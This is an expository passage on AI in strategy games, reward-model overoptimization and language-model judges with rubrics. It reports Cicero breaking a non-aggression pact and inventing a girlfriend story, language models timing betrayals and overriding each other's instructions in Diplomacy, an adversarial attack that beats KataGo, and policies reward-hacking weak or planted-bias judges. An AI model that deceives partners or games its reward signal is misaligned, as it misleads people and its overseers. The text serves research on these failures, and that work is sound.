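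Negotiation has the same problem. Suppose two players each demand a share of 100 dollars. They get what they demanded if the total is no more than 100, and nothing otherwise. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, and so are demands of 70 and 30. A program could learn through self-play that the player in the first seat demands 70 and the other demands 30. In the first seat, it would then get nothing when playing a person who expects an equal split and demands 50. Further self-play wouldn't correct this, because the program's copies would all follow the same convention.

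Ataraxos also set records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. But a program that sets a record at Hanabi may still be unable to cooperate with people, since a team of identical programs can use hints that no human partner would understand.

### Cicero and Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. They need allies to do well, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, learned to write messages from tens of thousands of human games. It also learned to predict the moves that people would make, and its planning kept its own moves close to those predictions. In simplified form, it chose an action *a* with probability proportional to

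τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a human player would choose the action, *Q*(*a*) is its estimated value, and λ sets how strongly the program keeps to human play.

Suppose people in a certain position attack an ally 10 per cent of the time and otherwise keep the peace. The program values attacking at 0.6 and peace at 0.5. If λ is 0.1, it attacks about 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.01, it attacks almost every time. A high λ keeps the program's behaviour understandable to human allies, while a low one lets it pursue small advantages that people would ignore.

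Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its developers reported that it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. This is good evidence that human data can make up for what self-play lacks, although not all of the league's players were experts.

Later researchers questioned how Cicero had achieved this. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that it made commitments it did not intend to keep and broke agreements with other players. In one case, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression pact. After a ten-minute outage, it explained its absence with a false story about a girlfriend.

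*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen further games with human players. Cicero consistently outplayed them but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. These findings are compatible, because a program can send false messages without being good at convincing people. They suggest that Cicero owed much of its success to tactics, which it could practise under exact rules, so the league result is weaker evidence about negotiation than it first appears.

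### The attack on Go programs

Unfamiliar play can also defeat a program in a two-player zero-sum game, because self-play finds only an approximate equilibrium. The clearest example comes from Go, where no information is hidden. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time.

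The attack succeeded even when KataGo used ten million search passes per move. More search apparently gave little protection because the network misjudged these positions. Such positions were probably rare in self-play, since neither side had learned to aim for them. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

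KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 search passes per move. KataGo then received further defensive training, but another attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search passes per move. The defences made attacks somewhat less successful, but KataGo still lost from positions that people find easy.

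These results are a reason for caution about the Stratego match. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, whereas the Go attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo for as long as they needed. A program that beats every champion may still have a serious weakness that none of them had time to find.

### Language models in poker, Diplomacy and war games

Language models can play any game that a prompt can describe, without training for that game. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues tested a range of them at two-player poker, where each played 5,000 hands against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released three years earlier, lost 136, about twice as much as a player would lose by always folding.

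Even GPT-5.3 misread its own cards, confusing hands of one suit with hands of two in about 2 per cent of cases. Its play was also too predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, for example, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands, so an observant player could infer what it held. The opponent in this test did not adapt, so the losses probably understate how vulnerable the models were.

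In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models rules written by experienced players, with guidance selected for each situation. This reduced GPT-5.5's losses against the same program from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The model needed no further training, but it benefited indirectly from equilibrium calculations because the experts had learned from poker solvers.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, covers 39 models and ten games. It found that a model strong in one kind of game was not necessarily strong in another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol initially had almost the same overall rating, but Opus 5 was better at most of the board games, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. In the bargaining game, the two sides exchange offers and messages without knowing how much the other values each item.

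The ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how well a model would bargain with a person. They also reduce every game to a win, a draw or a loss. This suits poker, but in bargaining both sides can gain from a good agreement.

Language models can now play complete games of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that larger models generally did better and that some timed their betrayals skilfully. The models were also open to manipulation by other models. Attempts to override a model's instructions succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and lies succeeded 11 per cent. The main opponents were small models, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models would do against experienced people.

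War games present a further difficulty because their designers have to decide what counts as success. In one scenario from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model leads a government facing overthrow and has 20 turns to respond. Under the instructions, defeat means national destruction and "all options must be considered", including nuclear ones. A model that escalates may be following this framing, and there are no comparable real crises to check its choice against. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is explicitly about models' tendencies in such scenarios, not the quality of their decisions.

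### The part of strategy these games cover

Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems if developers can build "fast, accurate simulators" of them. Stratego meets this condition because its legal moves are fixed, capturing the flag wins the game, and a program can play millions of games in a week. There is strong evidence that, under these conditions, search and learning can produce programs that bluff, conceal their plans and act on incomplete information better than the best people.

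A company in a price war has a much less definite set of moves. It might lower its prices, buy its rival, sue it or leave the market, and its owners may disagree about whether they want profit or market share. Even with a complete list of moves and an agreed goal, the company would need to know how its customers, suppliers and allies would react. Self-play cannot supply that knowledge, which is why Cicero had to learn from records of human games.

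## Learned reward models and what happens when they are optimized

Stratego ends when a player captures the flag, but no rule determines which of two summaries of an article is better. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model*, a network that predicts those choices. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without further human ratings. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and is a standard way to make a language model into a useful assistant. It is also the best-studied test of whether search and learning can work with a score that is only roughly right.

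### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, *r*. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, which dates from 1952, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A gap of two points gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

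The training loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two scores.

A reward model's predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Unlike a captured flag, which means that a player has won, a score of 2 therefore doesn't by itself mean that an answer is good.

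### The penalty for moving away

The comparisons cover the kind of answers that the policy gave before training. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers less and less like them, or, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) put it in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, to extrapolate rather than interpolate. Developers usually subtract a penalty to limit this. The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

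*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, that answer loses 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points.

The average of that logarithm over the new policy's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved. Its unit here is the *nat*. A policy that now always gives an answer it used to give a quarter of the time has moved ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

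*Best-of-n selection* does not require training the policy. The system draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which produces a divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 16 answers, this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many answers, so 60,000 answers produce only about 10 nats.

### The gold-model experiment

To find out when a rising score stops meaning better answers, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels,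 and then optimized a policy against each proxy.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is *overoptimization*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

- best-of-*n* selection: *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*);
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*).

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *b* measures how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

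The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where the gain is *a*²/4*b*. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 4, the gain is back to zero, and the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. The second curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and falls more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies that the score rises infinitely steeply at the start. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection to reach the same score, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to a safe number for the other.

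One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a very small proxy.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model picked the right answer from ten candidates but picked nonsense from a hundred. The gold model was also wrong, since it scored "pothole" above "sponge". The experiment measures how far the small proxy model drifts from the large gold model, but not how far the gold model drifts from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the experiment's main limitation.

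### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores would not by itself produce the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, and a score 8 points above average corresponds to 4 points. On average, half of any gain in score is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer.

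Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers. This preference does little harm until optimization produces answers longer than any in the comparisons. Other accidental patterns can have the same effect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

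The penalty did not prevent this. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall even without a separate reward model, when they trained policies directly on comparisons.

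### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. In the invented example, reducing *b* from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 4 nats to 6.25 and raises the gain there from 1 to 1.25. Reaching the new peak by selection takes about 1,400 answers instead of 150. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar benefit from size. Training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise the score by making answers longer, whereas lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

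Training on more comparisons also helped, but in the 2022 experiment proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

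√min(log *M*, *K*).

Optimization beyond about log *M* nats therefore adds nothing and risks making the answers worse. The experiments on the effect of *M* used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the best gold score each proxy could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The formula fitted these peak scores closely, and fairly well even when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the finding that the peak score grows slowly with *M*.

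Taken at face value, the formula means that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. But the theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Comparing the improved policy's own answers could help much more.

### Collecting fresh labels

Developers often collect such comparisons, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model in place of people. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed above it even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end.

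The results depended heavily on how the rounds were run. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Resetting the policy to its starting point before each round was the most reliable choice, because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. The models were tiny by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may be different for larger models.

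This remedy depends on people still being able to tell which answer is better, and soon enough for the next round. That assumption is reasonable for a summary but much less reasonable for a five-year business plan.

### Ensembles and shared errors

As with learned models of an environment, developers can train several reward models and distrust answers that receive very different scores. Suppose five models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1.4, but a cautious system uses the lowest score, −1, so an answer has to score well on all five models to be rated highly.

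Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They scored each answer with five reward models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, they saw no overoptimization in best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required a small divergence penalty. A single reward model needed a divergence penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

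Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Combining models with different pretraining helped, but all of them shared some errors, so policies still learned to write summaries that were too long when trained for quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy.

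The two results fit together if ensembles mainly remove accidental errors and leave those that come from the comparisons themselves.

### Rare but enormous errors

The error can be large even when the divergence is small. Suppose the starting policy has one chance in a trillion of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. If training raises this to one chance in 100,000, the average score rises by 10 points. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, and 99,999 answers in 100,000 are no better than before.

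Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, there are always policies that earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the original model and no improvement in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty on divergence keeps improving the answers.

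The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores and found none that would give a policy much reward for little divergence. This is somewhat reassuring about current reward models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They also note that this particular failure can't occur when the score has a fixed maximum, as it does in a pass-or-fail check. A score such as a company's profit may have no fixed maximum.

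### Accurate reward models that train badly

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not reliably predict the results of training with it, so developers cannot simply use the most accurate model. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of this kind, is a good guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-*n* selection. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests' rankings of reward models with the results of reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.37 for its own test and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two.

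*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. They scored about the same on standard tests, and the training reward rose steadily with both. One policy kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed on general knowledge, science, code and following instructions. The policy that collapsed was trained with the larger reward model, which had 32 billion parameters compared with 14 billion for the other, so a larger reward model does not guarantee a better policy.

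Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reasoning in reward models more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using creative writing. Their gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with held-out votes 79 per cent of the time. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the gold model's choices more often than those that answered immediately. Yet policies trained with the immediate-answer models were better in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a policy trained with a reasoning model that was 79.2 per cent accurate was better than one trained with a later version of the same model that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

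This doesn't show that reasoning harms a reward model, because the models with and without reasoning were trained differently, and the gold model answered without reasoning, which may have favoured models like it. When another judge compared the best stories from two of the settings, the policies trained without reasoning won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold model also gave high ratings to a policy that began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. A reader might like that line once, but a reward model that is given two stories at a time cannot detect the repetition.

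### How much optimization each kind of score can bear

In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the log *M* limit applies to learned scores but not to exact ones, which don't depend on a sample of comparisons. Only *K* limits the gain from an exact score. If quality follows a normal distribution, the gain from *K* nats cannot exceed √(2*K*) standard deviations. For best-of-16 selection this limit is 1.92, and an exact score achieves 1.77. Further search brings diminishing gains but doesn't make the result worse. FunSearch's cap-set check, for example, was as reliable for the last candidate as for the first.

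*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps on mathematics, coding and logic problems, using fixed rules to check the answers. Its success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Every 400 steps, the developers made the latest policy the new reference for the divergence penalty, so the penalty slowed changes to the policy without tying it to the original model.

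DeepSeek trained a reward model for general helpfulness using 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by another of its language models. It used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training risked reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Some of that fall could have been skill lost by training on other tasks, rather than a result of reward hacking.

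The ratio of 10,400 steps to 400 is consistent with the experiments on overoptimization, but it does not apply generally, since a step can change a policy a little or a lot. Search and learning do not strictly need an automatic verifier, because a learned score can support a useful amount of training. The amount depends on how many comparisons people have made, how well the reward model generalizes from them and whether anyone can supply new ones. Exact checks can have loopholes too, as AlphaEvolve's users found, but a programmer can often close one by changing a few lines of code. Correcting a reward model usually takes new comparisons, and somebody first has to notice that the high-scoring answers have become worse.

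## Language-model judges, rubrics and proofs without a proof checker

A reward model gives each answer a number but no reasons. Developers can instead ask a general-purpose language model, called a *language-model judge*, to grade answers. The judge often uses a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should include and avoid. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers adapted rubrics from education. The most detailed rubrics consist entirely of yes-or-no questions. Each question is much like a software test, except that a language model decides whether the answer passes.

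### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method with rubrics to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions that no program can mark.

1. A stronger language model reads a question and a trusted reference answer. It then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
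2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge grades each answer against the criteria, and the grades are combined into one reward.
4. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

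where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9.

Suppose somebody asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. The answer must say to call an ambulance (essential), should list other warning signs (important), may explain the possible causes (optional) and must not suggest driving to hospital (pitfall). An answer that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets the other three criteria also scores 0.66.

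In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10, so nobody has to set exact weights. It gave the best results overall, but it is harder to see why an answer received its grade.

### How much rubrics improved training

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Policies trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those trained with a judge without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 per cent.

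A further comparison used some of HealthBench's own questions for training and others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

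A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and using both helped most. The method therefore works best where someone has already written a good answer.

A weakness of the main HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but more reliable, because those questions have fixed answers.

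A fixed rubric also seems to stop helping fairly soon. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026) trained a small model to write fiction and found that its reward under a fixed rubric kept rising after its stories had stopped getting better. Their method instead introduces a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model judges the trained model's stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

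With this method, the policy was still improving after 1,000 steps. Human evaluators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. Their preference is stronger evidence than another AI judge's verdict, and the result shows that a model can improve with a judge no more capable than itself.

### Credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined what goes wrong when a policy trains against a rubric for a long time. They trained with one judge and checked its grades with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which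 had agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for things the answers didn't do. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow.

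HealthBench scores showed the same difference. They improved until training ended under the strong judge, but under the weak judge they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, a pattern much like that in the overoptimization curves for reward models.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In just over a third, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, if a criterion asks for a blood test and the reason for it, an answer that only recommends the test might pass. In other cases, the judge credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the general topic when the criterion required a specific claim.

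A panel of frontier models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. If training is working, this likelihood should rise as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

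### What a rubric leaves out

A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

After training, the policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. Overall quality fell less when the policy was trained with the strong judge. It dropped by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge.

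The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 per cent was on avoiding faults or getting the facts right. A policy can collect most of the reward by adding material, and the answers did become longer, with more claims overall and more false ones. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might include.

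Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving faults more weight and updating rubrics during training, but they did not test either remedy. They ran each setup only once, and their panel might miss the same faults as the training judges.

Overall preference is also an imperfect standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared 26,804 blind choices between medical answers with clinicians' ratings for accuracy and harmlessness, and found that preference was a poor guide to safety. A panel that likes short answers could therefore undervalue a long, careful one. A preference for short answers probably doesn't account for the earlier result, though, because factual correctness fell too.

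### Judges with planted biases

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a judge's biases, so they can't tell how much of a rising score comes from better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases. One judge graded each answer normally, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a particular irrelevant feature. They tested four such features, each on health questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format.

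In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its normal grade levelled off or fell. The hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when good answers had often contained the feature from the beginning, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. In the other two runs, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

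The damage from hacking varied. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, but in the other two health runs with hacking it ended slightly above where it began. On the instruction-following test, all three policies that learned to collect the bonus ended up worse than the original model. Training with a biased judge can thus leave a policy better or worse than before, and one can't tell which from the judge's scores.

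### When a weak judge still helps

A judge that is often wrong can still help a system choose between two answers, as long as it picks the right one more than half the time when only one is right. If a policy is right 30 per cent of the time, a judge that chooses correctly in 60 per cent of such pairs raises success to 34.2 per cent. A judge that chooses correctly in 77 per cent raises it to 41.3 per cent, and a perfect judge raises it to 51 per cent.

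These figures assume that nothing has optimized the candidates to fool the judge. Suppose that some wrong answers have a feature that makes the judge always prefer them to a right answer. Once these make up a sixth of all wrong answers, the 60 per cent judge picks the right answer only half the time, which is no better than chance. The 77 per cent judge falls to that level when they make up just over a third. Choosing between two answers does little to make such answers more common, but thousands of training steps can make them much more common.

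Motwani and colleagues found that small models could pick out their own better stories. When a model wrote several drafts and chose one by comparing them in pairs, GPT-5.2 picked the chosen draft over a single unselected one more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for the larger of the two models tested.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

Mathematics provides the strongest case for training with a language-model judge. AlphaProof relied on Lean to check its work, so every problem had to be stated in Lean first. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learns to write proofs with a language model as the grader. The grader checks the proofs for errors, and its verdicts serve as the reward for training the proof-writing model. That model also learns to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting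 them.

A grader can report errors that aren't there, so DeepSeek added a further check on whether the reported errors are real. In a hypothetical example, one reading of a flawed proof finds the error 30 per cent of the time, and one reading of a correct proof reports a false error 5 per cent of the time. With 16 independent readings, the grader would find the error in 99.7 per cent of flawed proofs, but it would also report a false error in 56 per cent of correct ones.

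Now suppose the second check confirms 90 per cent of the real errors and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones. The system still catches 99.3 per cent of the flawed proofs, while false alarms fall to about 4 per cent of the correct ones. By spending more computation on checking, DeepSeek could label increasingly difficult proofs without human markers and use the labels to improve the grader. The percentages assume that the readings are independent, but 16 readings by the same model may all miss the same subtle gap.

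Proofs suit this method because a single wrong step makes a proof invalid, and a reader can usually confirm an error once someone points it out. Confirming a reported error is therefore easier than finding one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition problems.

AI systems have since moved well beyond competitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the three withdrawn preprints contained a sign error. The proof checker Lean is designed to catch such mistakes, but when a manuscript has no code, a person or a language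 model has to find them.

In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This account of how OpenAI used the model doesn't establish whether its training relied on Lean, a grader like DeepSeek's, or both. Although the manuscripts are strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, they are therefore weak evidence about which kind of evaluator made it possible.

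### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no single step that a grader can show to be invalid, because its value depends on what the research would find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

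The researchers' first opinions agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements that researchers were strongly confident about. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For these pairs, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

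Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. The rest were not clearly better than chance. Fable 5's lead may be partly luck, since the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60 per cent on 92 questions. But Fable 5 scored only 48 per cent when it did little reasoning, which suggests that reasoning helped.

Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

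Baig and colleagues expected that future models could close the gap. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance may be noise, but the results showed no sign of the expected improvement.

The researchers' choices are an uncertain standard because they are opinions about work that nobody had carried out. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 also used little effort and had no web search. More time might have improved both sets of judgements.

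*TasteVal* (2026) instead sets its standard by having human experts attempt research tasks themselves. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the topic, then worked within a fixed computing budget and time limit. They could use an AI assistant to write code, but not to help design experiments or interpret the results. The standard for each task is the best of at least two experts' attempts. This avoids relying on opinions about work nobody has carried out, but it suits only tasks where somebody can score an attempt soon after it ends.

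### Making part of a task checkable

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides its rubrics for questions about images on this basis. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. A language-model judge handles only the remaining criteria.

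The model that copies the value from an answer isn't given the correct value, because it might report that instead. The judge isn't given the image, because it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never stated it. The reward is also zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so the reply that left out the ambulance would get no reward.

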